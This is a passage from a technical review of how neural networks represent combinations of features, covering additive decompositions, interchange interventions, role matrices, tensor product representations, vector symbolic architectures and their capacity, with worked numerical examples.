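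1. averages all the vectors, which gives the grand mean;
2. averages the vectors that share a value, such as red, and subtracts the grand mean, which gives the mean effect of that value;
3. adds the grand mean and the relevant mean effects to get an additive prediction for each combination;
4. subtracts the prediction from the actual vector, which leaves the interaction.

The result is the share of the variance that the mean effects account for, often written R², with the rest left to interactions.

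For the conjunctive code, the grand mean is (2, 2, 1), the mean effect of red is (2, 0, 1) and that of circle is (0, 2, 1). Adding these three vectors gives a prediction of (4, 4, 3) for the red circle, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 1), or w/4. The remainders for the other three objects have the same length. Summed over the four objects, the squared distance from the grand mean is 44, of which colour accounts for 20, shape for 20 and the interaction for 4. R² is therefore 40/44, or 91 per cent, even though w is as long as u and v. Part of w counts towards the mean effects, because the average difference between red and blue objects is u + w/2.

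R² is also hard to interpret without a baseline. The local code has no shared parts, but with n colours and n shapes its R² is still 2/(n + 1), which is 67 per cent for a two-by-two table and 18 per cent for a ten-by-ten table.

*Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to any number of features. Every table of vectors decomposes uniquely into one component for each subset of the features. With colour, shape and size, there are eight components: the grand mean, three for single features, three for pairwise interactions and one for the three-way interaction.

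The method's best-known application is to CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one vector space. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) averaged the vectors of captions such as "an image of a [attribute] [object]" to get "ideal words". They proved that these averages give the closest additive approximation to the caption vectors in squared distance. The ideal word for "green" depends on which objects are in the table and differs from CLIP's vector for "green" alone.

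A dataset with 115 adjectives and 245 objects has 28,175 possible pairs. Ideal words represent them with 360 vectors, one for each adjective and each object, by adding two vectors for each pair. CLIP named the correct pair for 7.7 per cent of the images when each pair had its own caption, 11.5 per cent with ideal words, and 10.0 per cent with vectors for the separate real words. On a second dataset, of shoes, ideal words did slightly worse than the full captions, at 10.8 against 12.4 per cent. Additive vectors can therefore replace the full-caption vectors in this task, although accuracy was low throughout.

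An untrained network can look additive too. On the adjective–object captions, the average squared remainder was 0.23 for the trained encoder and 0.04 for one with random weights. Trager and colleagues conclude that embeddings are already compositional at initialisation. The captions reuse the same words, and even a random encoder's embeddings reflect this repetition. For words such as "king" and "queen", which share no text, only the trained encoder showed the additive pattern. The random encoder also placed all captions closer together, with an average squared distance of 0.10 between them, compared with 0.78 for the trained encoder. Relative to that distance, the random encoder's remainder was larger, at 0.40 compared with 0.29. The remainder also grew, as expected, when a table included idioms such as "cold shoulder".

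In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) applied the decomposition to three families of image models. They kept only the directions that linear probes for the features used, then rescaled them so that a few dominant directions could not inflate the score. The mean effects accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. The models are therefore more additive than chance, but much of the variance in these directions remains unexplained.

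### Predicting combinations left out of the fit

A fit to a complete table may succeed only because it has enough free parameters. A stricter test fits the vectors to some combinations and predicts the rest. In the two-by-two table, three objects determine an additive prediction for the red circle:

red square + blue circle − blue square = (4, 4, 0)

This is exact for the additive code. For the conjunctive code, the error is w, which has squared length 16. The squared error was only 1 when the fit included the red circle, because the fit could spread the interaction over all four objects. A lookup table fails this test because it has no entries for unseen combinations.

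In an additive code, the representations of a few combinations determine all the others. One starting combination and every combination that differs from it in a single feature are enough. With k features of n values each, that makes 1 + k(n − 1) combinations, or 19 out of 100 for ten colours and ten shapes.

Simple averages no longer isolate each feature's effect when combinations are missing. Without the red circle, the average red object in the additive code is (4, 0, 0) and the average blue object is (0, 2, 0). Their difference, (4, −2, 0), includes some of the effect of shape as well as the effect of colour. Fitting all the vectors jointly by least squares avoids this error. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) treats identifying the factors as the main challenge when unlikely combinations are missing from the data.

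*Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) reports this kind of test on several embeddings, with a control that pairs the features with the wrong vectors. For sentences, additive predictions of unseen combinations were substantially closer to the true vector when features and vectors were correctly paired than when the pairing was shuffled. The advantage was similar for SBERT and GPT embeddings and smaller for Llama embeddings. In word2vec, adding the vectors for a root and its suffixes also predicted the vectors of unseen words fairly well.

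One can also leave combinations out of a probe's training data, which removes the false success on the local code. If the training data for a "red" probe contains no red circles, the red-circle unit is never active during training. If that unit's weight starts at zero, it stays at zero, and the probe has no basis for classifying a red circle as red.

Uselis and colleagues proved that if linear probes meet two conditions, the representation must be a sum of one vector per feature value, and switching one feature's value must change the representation at right angles to the change from switching any other. The probes must classify every combination of features correctly, and their probabilities must not depend on which of the permitted sets of combinations they were trained on. The proof assumes binary features and probes trained by gradient descent on a standard classification loss.

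In the conjunctive code, the probe's result depends on which object is left out of the training set. Gradient descent on this loss tends towards the boundary farthest from the training examples on both sides. If the red circle is left out, the boundary between red and blue is x₁ = 2, and the probe classifies the red circle correctly. If the red square is left out, the boundary is x₁ + x₃ = 4, and the red square lies exactly on it. In the additive code, the boundary is x₁ = 2 whichever object is left out.

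In the image models, Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10 per cent of the combinations and tested them on others. Probes tended to be more accurate on unseen combinations in models whose representations were more additive. This correlation across models does not show that additivity caused the accuracy. Training had also brought the feature directions closer to right angles. The average cosine similarity across features was 0.09 to 0.12 in trained models, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model.

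A combination left out of the fit may still have been common in the network's training data. If so, a successful test shows that the representation is regular, but not that the network can represent combinations absent from that data.

### Definitions based on description length

Andreas excludes lookup tables by restricting the operation in advance. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, count the cost of the operation instead. Their definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. To output a set of representations Z, the program writes a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each one, turns the sentences W into vectors with a function f, and corrects the remaining errors. The compositionality of Z is

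C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

The numerator is the length of the whole program, and the denominator is the length of only f and the corrections. The ratio is high when the representations vary widely and a short function rebuilds them from parts.

Suppose a sample contains 10,000 objects, drawn from ten equally likely colours and ten equally likely shapes, and each vector takes 100 bits to write down. The sentences take about 66,400 bits. An additive code needs 20 vectors, or 2,000 bits, ignoring the few bits needed to specify addition, so its ratio is (66,400 + 2,000) / 2,000, or about 34. A code with an arbitrary vector for every coloured shape needs 100 vectors, or 10,000 bits, so its ratio is about 7.6. A constant code doesn't depend on the sentences, so its ratio is about 1.

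The definition therefore gives low scores to lookup tables and constant codes, and it doesn't require an operation or a list of parts to be specified in advance. The parts are whatever symbols make the program shortest. *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality* applies a similar principle to languages, where the best grammar minimises its own length plus the length of the data encoded with it.

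However, K is uncomputable. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated C(Z) for artificial codes whose generating programs they knew, but for learned systems they estimated only a version in which the sentences are given. When two networks learned to communicate without further constraints, their language scored 1, the minimum, meaning its mapping from sentences to objects was arbitrary. Periodically resetting the networks and training them on the previous generation's language raised the score. Even a high score does not show which operation combines the parts, because adding and concatenating vectors both have short descriptions.

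### Interchange interventions

A network may contain a well-organised representation that its later layers do not use. Interchange interventions directly test whether the network uses a representation. They need a base input, a source input and a hypothesis about which part of the network's state carries a given variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines the intervention as running the network on the base input while setting the chosen part of its state to the value it would have had for the source input.

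*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) gives an example in which the base is X d Y c, the source is b 4 a 1, and the swap targets the first and third positions. If the swap transfers only those two items, the network should output b d a c. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *PLOT* (2026) defines as the fraction of base–source pairs for which the network's output matches that of the hypothesised causal model after the corresponding swap.

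For the coloured shapes, suppose the hypothesis is that the first coordinate carries colour, and the network answers whether the object is a red circle. Replacing the first coordinate of a blue circle's state with that of a red square's gives (4, 4, 0) in both codes, and the correct answer is yes.

- In the additive code, a readout that answers yes when x₁ + x₂ > 6 gives the right answer for all 16 pairs of base and source.
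- In the conjunctive code, the same readout also succeeds on all 16 pairs, because it ignores the third unit.
- In the conjunctive code, a readout that answers yes when x₃ > 2 ignores the swap completely. It is still right for 12 of the 16 pairs, because in those cases the swap should not change the answer.

Two networks with identical representations can therefore give different results, and analysing the vectors alone could not reveal this. Accuracy also needs a baseline, because a swap with no effect scores 75 per cent on the last readout but zero on the four pairs where the answer should change.

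Even a successful swap supports a claim only under a particular alignment, which is the researcher's choice of which part of the state corresponds to which variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) rotates the state and then aligns each variable with a linear subspace. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a more general procedure, in which the researcher uses a reversible function to convert the state into new coordinates, makes the swap there and converts the result back.

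If this translation is flexible enough, the lookup table problem returns. Suppose we subtract x₁x₂/4 from the third coordinate of the conjunctive code, swap the first coordinate, and then add x₁x₂/4 computed from the new values. The readout x₃ > 2 now succeeds on all 16 pairs. The network does use colour here, but this success is not evidence that colour and shape combine additively, because the translation supplied the interaction between them.

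A failed swap is also ambiguous. The variable may be somewhere else in the state, or the swap may have produced a state that the network never normally reaches. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that, for neural networks, it may be more natural to set variables only to values that arise in the model. A swap limited to such values can still produce a state that never arises. In the conjunctive code, for example, each coordinate of (4, 4, 0) occurs for some object, but no object has that combination.

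### Presence, form and use

| Result | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe reads "red" | The information is present and linearly readable | The form of the combination, and its use |
| A fixed operation has a low TRE, or interactions are small relative to a baseline | The operation approximately describes the combinations in the table | Other combinations, and use |
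| The fitted vectors predict combinations left out of the fit | The same form extends to those combinations | Use |
| A swap changes the output as the hypothesis predicts | The network uses the swapped part, under the chosen alignment | Whether the form is additive |

Researchers can test form and use together by fitting an operation to some combinations, using it to predict the state for a missing combination, and putting that state into the network. In the conjunctive code, addition predicts the state (4, 4, 0) for a red circle. A network that reads x₁ + x₂ treats this state as a red circle, so addition describes the code adequately for that network despite the large w. A network that reads x₃ does not treat the state as a red circle, and an additive account leaves out the only unit it reads.

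## Role matrices, tensor products and their compressed forms

Adding a vector for each role as well as for each word doesn't record who does what, for the same reason that addition failed with the coloured shapes. "Cat chases dog" becomes (cat + subject) + (dog + object), and "dog chases cat" becomes (dog + subject) + (cat + object), which is the same sum. To keep the two apart, the role has to change its filler's vector before the addition, which means that a table of fillers against roles must have a non-zero interaction vector. The operations below all do this by some kind of multiplication. They differ mainly in how much space they need and how much noise they add.

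### Role matrices

A role matrix is a square matrix that multiplies the vector of whatever fills the role. With matrix A for the first place and B for the second, the code for the ordered pair (x, y) is

r = Ax + By

Wattenberg and Viégas trace this form to work by Mitchell and Lapata from 2008, who called it an additive model. Swapping x and y changes the code by

(Ax + By) − (Ay + Bx) = (A − B)(x − y)

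The two orders of x and y have different codes unless A − B maps x − y to zero. If A = B, the code depends only on the sum x + y.

The simplest choice gives each role its own coordinates. Let cat = (1, 0, 0, 0) and dog = (0, 1, 0, 0), let A leave a vector unchanged, and let B move every entry two places to the right. The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can ignore it:

- cat chases dog: (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)
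- dog chases cat: (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

Hinton and colleagues proposed a separate group of units for each role. The roles never interfere with each other, but the width of the representation grows with the number of roles. Ten roles with 500-dimensional fillers need 5,000 dimensions.

Random orthogonal matrices avoid this growth. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the space, so it preserves lengths and angles. To test whether feature i is present in x, one takes the inner product of r with Avᵢ instead of vᵢ:

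⟨r, Avᵢ⟩ = ⟨Ax, Avᵢ⟩ + ⟨By, Avᵢ⟩ = ⟨x, vᵢ⟩ + ⟨By, Avᵢ⟩

The term ⟨x, vᵢ⟩ is the reading that x would give on its own, and ⟨By, Avᵢ⟩ is interference from the other role. Two random unit vectors in n dimensions have an inner product of about 1/√n, so k other unit-length terms add an error of about √(k/n). With ten other terms in 1,000 dimensions, the error is about 0.1.

One can also recover the whole filler. Multiplying by the transpose Aᵀ, which reverses an orthogonal A, gives

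Aᵀr = x + AᵀBy

The unwanted part AᵀBy is as long as y, but its direction is essentially random, so it resembles no known filler. Comparing the result with a list of known vectors and choosing the most similar one, a step called cleanup, usually gives x.

With role matrices, m features in two roles need 2m nearly perpendicular vectors, and a search for features may list each one twice. The matrices also need enough rank. If A maps many directions to zero, only the features whose vectors keep most of their length can be read back. Wattenberg and Viégas note that attention layers, which copy information from one token to another, do something like role-matrix binding, but that each of their output matrices has low rank and nothing guarantees that different ones are nearly perpendicular.

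Gallant and Okaywe (2013), in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, put a sum of words into each role. For "the smart girl saw the gray elephant", leaving out some additional labels, the code is

V = M_actor(the + smart + girl) + M_verb(saw) + M_object(the + gray + elephant)

"Smart" and "girl" share a matrix, so the code connects the adjective with the right noun. The code doesn't preserve word order within a phrase, so each phrase has to be a group of words whose order doesn't matter.

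It is easy to check from this code whether the actor is smart, but harder to check whether "smart" and "girl" are in the same phrase, whichever phrase that is. Gallant and Okaywe score each phrase for both words together and take the largest score. With word vectors of length one, this is about 2 if the words share a phrase and about 1 if they are in different phrases. Adding the scores instead would give about 2 in both cases. Binding keeps this information in the code, but no linear readout can extract it, for the same reason that none could select just black circles and white triangles.

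A single matrix M can also encode order if the network applies it repeatedly. At each step, the network multiplies its current state by M and adds the new input, as a simple recurrent network does. After three phrases, the state is M²(phrase 1) + M(phrase 2) + phrase 3.

Gallant and Okaywe suggest filling M with random entries of +1 and −1, but multiplying by such a matrix makes a typical vector about √n times longer. In 1,000 dimensions, the M² term is then about 1,000 times as long as the term without a matrix. They correct this by rescaling after each step. Even with rescaling, a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and repeated multiplication compounds the difference. *Orthogonal Matrices for MBAT Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2022) recommends random orthogonal matrices instead, which preserve every vector's length through any number of multiplications.

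### Trees from two matrices

A code r has the same width as its fillers, so it can fill a role in another code, and role matrices can be nested. For a binary tree, let M₁ mark a left child and M₂ a right child. A parent with children c₁ and c₂ then has the code M₁c₁ + M₂c₂. Gallant and Okaywe define this operation for parse trees, and Wattenberg and Viégas describe it as a linear version of the tree-shaped neural networks that were popular before transformers.

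The phrase "old men and women" has two readings, depending on whether "old" applies to the women. Ignoring "and", they are:

- [old [men women]]: M₁·old + M₂M₁·men + M₂M₂·women
- [[old men] women]: M₁M₁·old + M₁M₂·men + M₂·women

Each word's vector is multiplied by the product of the matrices on the path from the root to that word. The path to "men" is right then left in one reading and left then right in the other, so M₁M₂ and M₂M₁ must differ. The inner product ⟨r, M₂M₁v⟩ tests whether a word v is at the end of the path right then left.

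The vector stays the same width at any depth, but each additional word adds noise. A full binary tree with five levels of branching has 32 words. In 1,000 dimensions with orthogonal matrices, the other 31 words add noise of about √(31/1,000), or 0.18, to the reading of any one word.

### Tensor products

In 1990 Paul Smolensky described a code that combines two vectors, one for the filler and one for the role. Their tensor product f ⊗ r is the table of all products of an entry of f with an entry of r, or f rᵀ in matrix notation. The code for a structure is the sum over all its pairs:

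T = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ = Σ fᵢrᵢᵀ

Take cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), and write a matrix row by row with a slash between the rows. Then:

- cat chases dog: cat ⊗ subject + dog ⊗ object = [1 0 / 0 0] + [0 0 / 0 1] = [1 0 / 0 1]
- dog chases cat: dog ⊗ subject + cat ⊗ object = [0 0 / 1 0] + [0 1 / 0 0] = [0 1 / 1 0]

The left column contains the subject and the right column contains the object. "Cat chases dog" gives the identity matrix, and "dog chases cat" gives the same matrix with its columns swapped.

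Unbinding means recovering the filler of a given role. Multiplying T by a vector u gives

Tu = Σ fᵢ(rᵢ · u)

so each filler appears in proportion to the overlap between its role vector and u. To isolate one role's filler, u must have an inner product of 1 with that role and 0 with all the others. Zhang and McCoy show that such unbinding vectors exist for every role if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In the example, the role vectors are perpendicular and have length one, so each serves as its own unbinding vector. Multiplying [1 0 / 0 1] by (1, 0) gives (1, 0), which is "cat". Multiplying [0 1 / 1 0] by (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which is "dog".

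Now let the roles overlap, with subject = (1, 0) as before but object = (0.6, 0.8). The code for "cat chases dog" becomes

T = [1 0 / 0 0] + [0 0 / 0.6 0.8] = [1 0 / 0.6 0.8]

Using the subject's own vector to unbind gives T(1, 0) = (1, 0.6), which is cat + 0.6 dog. The error arises because the object role has an overlap of 0.6 with the subject role. The correct unbinding vector is u = (1, −0.75), since

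- subject · u = 1
- object · u = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0

This gives Tu = (1, 0.6 − 0.6) = (1, 0), which is exactly "cat". For the object, the unbinding vector is (0, 1.25).

Both unbinding vectors have length 1.25, so they can amplify noise in T by up to a quarter. The amplification grows as the roles become more similar. If their overlap were 0.99 instead of 0.6, the unbinding vectors would be about 7 long.

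Overlapping roles have an advantage, however. The inner product of two bound pairs is the product of the separate inner products:

⟨f ⊗ r, f′ ⊗ r′⟩ = ⟨f, f′⟩⟨r, r′⟩

With perpendicular roles, "cat as subject" is no more similar to "cat as object" than to "dog as object". If the roles overlap by 0.6, a readout for cats as subjects also responds to cats as objects, at 60 per cent strength. Some similarity is useful if a later layer has to treat "the girl saw the elephant" and "the elephant was seen by the girl" as related. Gallant and Okaywe use random matrices, which make the codes for the same word in different roles nearly perpendicular. They restore some similarity by adding the plain sum of the words to the bound code.

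If there are more roles than dimensions, the role vectors must be linearly dependent. Suppose we add verb = (0, 1) to the example. Then object = 0.6 subject + 0.8 verb. Any vector perpendicular to subject and verb is also perpendicular to object, so no unbinding vector can isolate the object. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that one can often still recover the fillers accurately in such cases.

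The larger disadvantage is size. If fillers have d_f dimensions and roles have d_r, the code has d_f × d_r numbers, however many pairs it contains. A structure used as a filler is already a matrix, so binding it to a role multiplies the size by d_r again. With 50-dimensional fillers and 10-dimensional roles, a code has 500 numbers for a flat structure, 5,000 with one level of nesting and 50,000 with two.

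### Tensor products as role matrices

A network's layer has a fixed width, which may differ from d_f × d_r, so McCoy and colleagues apply a linear map after the tensor product. They flatten the matrix T into a vector, vec(T), multiply it by a matrix W and add a constant vector b. The map can also rotate or stretch the space, or reorder its coordinates, so a network's activations need not look like a table of products.

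The result is a sum over role matrices. To show this, take a single pair f ⊗ r and write its columns one below the other. The first column is r₁f, the second is r₂f, and so on, where r₁, r₂, … are the entries of r. Divide W into blocks of columns in the same way, W = [W₁ W₂ …], with one block for each entry of r. Then

W vec(f rᵀ) = r₁W₁f + r₂W₂f + … = (r₁W₁ + r₂W₂ + …)f

The bracket is a matrix that depends only on the role. Calling it A_r and adding up all the pairs gives

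W vec(Σ fᵢrᵢᵀ) + b = Σ A_{rᵢ}fᵢ + b, with A_r = Σ r_jW_j

Applying a linear map W to a tensor product is therefore equivalent to multiplying each filler by its role matrix and adding the results, where each role matrix depends linearly on its role vector. The role matrix is W₁ for subject = (1, 0) and 0.6W₁ + 0.8W₂ for object = (0.6, 0.8). If W leaves vec(T) unchanged, the two sentences with perpendicular roles become (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), the same codes as in the first example with role matrices.

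Conversely, any sum over k role matrices can be written as a linearly transformed tensor product. If the role vectors are (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, and the blocks of W are the role matrices, each role selects its own matrix. The two forms therefore describe the same codes, unless one limits the number of dimensions.

The matrices A_r need not be square, since they map d_f-dimensional fillers to vectors of the layer's width. The derivation also doesn't guarantee that unbinding still works, because if W maps two different tensors to the same vector, no readout can recover which one was encoded.

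### When the factored form is a real constraint

The sequence analogies showed that a code can have a separate, unrelated vector for each pair of an item and a position. Whether a tensor product rules out such a code depends on the dimensions of its fillers and roles.

Suppose the filler vectors are one-hot, each with its 1 in a different position, and the role vectors are too. Then f ⊗ r has a single non-zero entry, in a position unique to that pair, and W maps it to one column of W. The columns of W can be any vectors, so this tensor product can reproduce any set of vectors for the pairs. McCoy and colleagues point out that this can happen whenever the filler vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are fillers, and the role vectors have at least as many as there are roles.

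Finding a matrix that maps "5 in first place" to "5 in second place", and does the same for the other digits, may mean little. Such a matrix would exist even if the vectors were random, because ten random vectors in a wide layer are linearly independent, and some matrix always maps ten linearly independent vectors to any ten others.

The tensor product form does constrain the code if the fillers outnumber their dimensions. The filler vectors then satisfy some linear relation, which must hold in every role. For example, suppose four fillers share three dimensions and

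queen = king − man + woman

Since A_r is linear, A_r·queen = A_r·king − A_r·man + A_r·woman, whether r is the subject or the object. A code that assigns a free vector to each word-role pair could satisfy this relation for subjects but not for objects.

Linearly dependent roles impose a similar constraint. If the vector for second place is the average of those for first and third place, then "5 in second place" must be the average of "5 in first place" and "5 in third place", and the same is true for every other digit.

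These constraints make it possible to predict unseen pairs. Suppose a researcher has observed "king", "man" and "woman" in both roles but "queen" only as an object. The researcher can infer from the object vectors that queen = king − man + woman, provided that the object matrix maps different fillers to different vectors. Applying the same relation to the subject vectors gives the vector for "queen" as subject. In general, d_f linearly independent fillers in a role are enough to determine its matrix. If every filler had its own dimension, the observed pairs could not be used to predict the missing one.

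McCoy and colleagues checked this with an artificial encoder that assigned an unrelated random vector to each letter-position pair. They fitted a linearly transformed tensor product to it. The fit worked well on the training pairs, even though the encoder had no shared filler or role vectors, but it failed completely on pairs left out of training. The same procedure did generalise to new pairs when the encoder was itself a random tensor product. A good fit on training pairs is therefore weak evidence of a factored code. In their tests with left-out pairs, they also added a penalty that pushes whole dimensions of the filler and role vectors to zero, so that the fit uses only the dimensions it needs.

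Parameter counts show how strong the constraint is in one case. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) read the board from a network trained on Othello, treating the 64 squares as roles and the three possible contents of a square as fillers. Separate linear probes have one direction for each pairing of square and content, which makes 192 directions of 512 numbers each, or 98,304 parameters. A tensor product probe with 52-dimensional roles and 2-dimensional fillers has 56,582 parameters and is still almost perfectly accurate.

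The real saving is smaller than these totals suggest. A probe's choice among three contents depends only on the differences between their scores, so it needs only two directions for each square, or 65,536 numbers in total. If the roles had 64 dimensions, the tensor product probe could reproduce any such set of directions. It is therefore constrained only because its roles have 52 dimensions instead of 64.

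### Circular convolution

Several schemes compress the tensor product into a vector as long as the filler, so the width stays fixed. They belong to a family called vector symbolic architectures, which use addition to collect items into a set and some form of multiplication to bind them. Fillers and roles are usually random vectors with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the early 1990s, bind with circular convolution. Number the entries of each vector from 0 to n − 1. The convolution of a role r with a filler f is

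(r ∗ f)_j = Σ r_k f_{j−k}, where the sum runs over all k and the indices wrap around at n

Each entry j adds up the products whose two indices sum to j, or to j + n. For r = (1, 2, 0) and f = (3, 0, 1):

- entry 0: r₀f₀ + r₁f₂ + r₂f₁ = 3 + 2 + 0 = 5
- entry 1: r₀f₁ + r₁f₀ + r₂f₂ = 0 + 6 + 0 = 6
- entry 2: r₀f₂ + r₁f₁ + r₂f₀ = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1

The tensor product of r and f has nine entries, and the convolution adds them in three groups of three to give (5, 6, 1). Convolution is therefore a tensor product followed by a fixed linear map whose matrix contains only zeros and ones.

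For a given role, circular convolution is also multiplication by a role matrix. If the role vector is [1 2 0], the matrix's columns are that vector shifted down by zero, one and two places, with entries wrapping around to the top, which gives [1 0 2 / 2 1 0 / 0 2 1]. A role therefore needs only n numbers, instead of the n² of a general matrix. Gallant and Okaywe note that convolution is also faster to compute, because it can use the fast Fourier transform.

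Multiplying by the transpose of the role matrix, which is the same as convolving with the role vector in reverse order, approximately undoes the binding. If the role is a random vector of length about one, the product of its matrix and the transpose has entries close to 1 on the diagonal and about 1/√n elsewhere. These small entries add up to noise about as long as the filler itself. Even with only one pair in the code and a very wide vector, the cosine similarity between the recovered filler and the true one is about 0.71, so cleanup is essential. An exact inverse usually exists, but it can greatly amplify noise from other pairs.

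A different choice of role vectors removes this part of the error. In Fourier terms, convolution multiplies each frequency component of the filler by the corresponding component of the role. If all the role's components have magnitude one, this only rotates the filler's components, and rotating them back recovers the filler exactly. The variant FHRR ensures this by using complex numbers of magnitude one as the entries of its vectors. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) tested several schemes by adding between 2 and 50 role–filler pairs and then unbinding them. FHRR needed the fewest dimensions overall to reach 99 per cent accuracy.

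### Elementwise products, exclusive-or and permutation

A simpler scheme multiplies the role and filler entry by entry. This keeps only the diagonal of their tensor product, and the role matrix has the role's entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Ross Gayler's Multiply-Add-Permute architecture (1998) uses vectors of +1 and −1. Since every entry squared is 1, multiplying by the role a second time undoes the binding exactly.

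Here is the cat and the dog with eight-dimensional vectors:

| Vector | Entries |
|---|---|
| cat | (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) |
| dog | (1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1) |
| subject | (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1) |
| object | (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1) |
| subject × cat | (1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1) |
| object × dog | (1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1) |
| code for "cat chases dog" | (2, −2, 2, 0, −2, 0, −2, 2) |
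| code × subject | (2, −2, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, −2) |

The last row is "cat" plus noise from the other pair. Its inner product is 12 with "cat" and 0 with "dog", so cleanup chooses "cat". The score for "cat" would be 8 without the noise, and "dog" in the object role adds the other 4. With other vectors, the noise could have lowered the score instead. Multiplying the code by "object" gives 12 for "dog" and 0 for "cat".

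Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter code, from 1994, uses vectors of zeros and ones and binds them with exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. For example, combining the role 0110 with the filler 0011 gives 0101, and combining that result with the role again returns the filler. If 0 stands for +1 and 1 for −1, this is the elementwise product, because equal signs multiply to +1 and unequal signs to −1. The operation combines two code vectors bit by bit and does not test whether exactly one of two features is present. To add several bound pairs, the code takes a majority vote for each bit.

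Elementwise products have trouble with nesting because binding twice with the same role cancels out. If a clause is the subject of a sentence and "cat" is the subject of the clause, the code contains subject × subject × cat, which is just "cat". Elementwise products also lose the order of the roles, because subject × object × cat equals object × subject × cat. Circular convolution doesn't cancel in this way, but it loses the order too. The order is lost because diagonal matrices commute with one another, as do the matrices of circular convolution. Representing a tree requires M₁M₂ and M₂M₁ to differ.

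Permutation, which moves the entries of a vector to new places, solves both problems. Let ρ be a fixed permutation, and apply it to a clause before binding the clause to its role. The nested subject becomes

subject × ρ(subject × cat) = subject × ρ(subject) × ρ(cat)

If subject is a random vector, ρ(subject) is almost unrelated to it, so the roles no longer cancel, and the code depends on their order. Permutation can also encode sequences without role vectors. The sequence A, B, C becomes A + ρ(B) + ρ²(C), where ρ² means applying ρ twice. Reversing the permutation twice and then applying cleanup recovers the third item.

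The four operations differ in what they store for each role and in whether a single pair can be recovered exactly:

| Operation | Role matrix | Numbers per role | Recovery of a single pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random orthogonal matrix | a random rotation or reflection | n² | exact |
| Circular convolution with random roles | shifted copies of the role vector | n | approximate |
| Elementwise product of signs | role vector on the diagonal | n | exact |
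| Permutation | one 1 in each row and column | n, or none if each role is a power of one fixed shift | exact |

McCoy and colleagues state that all major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of linearly transformed tensor products. We therefore cannot tell which of these operations a network uses from the fact that a tensor product fits it well. The majority vote is an exception to the algebra because it applies a non-linear step after the sum.

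### How much fits in one vector

All these codes add up several terms, so their capacity depends mainly on how many terms a sum can hold. For random vectors of +1 and −1 in n dimensions, the inner product of a vector with the sum is about n if the vector is one of the terms and about 0 if it isn't. With S terms, the noise in both cases is about √(Sn). The ratio of the gap to the noise is √(n/S), so n has to grow in proportion to S to keep this ratio constant.

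Gallant and Okaywe calculated the width at which, in at least 98 per cent of cases, every vector in the sum scores higher than every other vector in the vocabulary:

| Vectors in the sum | Other vectors in the vocabulary | Dimensions | Dimensions per vector in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 899 | 45 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 6,927 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 90,000 | 90 |

The width of 899 is a guaranteed bound, and the two larger widths are estimates. The required width is proportional to the number of vectors in the sum and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so a large vocabulary adds much less width than a long list.

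This is compatible with the result of Garg and colleagues that linear reading needs a width of the order of k² for k active features, because their requirement is stricter. It covers every possible set of active features, including the worst one, where all the interference has the same sign and grows in proportion to k. In a typical random set, positive and negative errors partly cancel, so the interference grows only as √k.

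Binding need not increase the required width much. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, analysed vectors of random signs that are bound by elementwise multiplication and then summed, with each entry of the sum rounded to +1 or −1 and ties broken at random. For a sum of s vectors from a vocabulary of d, a width of the order of s·log(d/δ) is enough to test membership with a failure probability of at most δ. They proved a bound of the same order for s role–filler pairs, provided that each role appears only once and no vector serves as both a role and a filler. For a sequence of L sets encoded by cyclic shifts, their bound is about L times as large. The proofs do not rule out smaller widths.

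Other operations on the code need a larger width. If the sums are not rounded, the inner product of two of them estimates how many items they share. To get the exact number, Clarkson and colleagues' bound requires a width proportional to the product of the two sets' sizes, times a logarithmic factor. For two sets of 100 items, that is on the order of 10,000 times the logarithmic factor. The bound for estimating the size of a set of bindings also rises steeply with the number of symbols in each binding.

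In *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020) found experimentally that the number of concepts a vector can effectively store has an upper limit that depends only on the vector's dimension. They tested plain sums and spatial codes built from convolution powers, which bind a vector to itself repeatedly.

Rounding is harmless if done once at the end, but not if done after every addition. Clarkson and colleagues proved that when r random sign vectors are added one at a time, with rounding after each step, an entry of the final vector matches the first vector with probability 1/2 + 1/2ʳ. For five vectors this is 53 per cent, barely better than chance, whereas a single majority vote over all five matches each of them with probability 69 per cent. A nested structure that is rounded at every level therefore loses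 its most deeply nested parts first.

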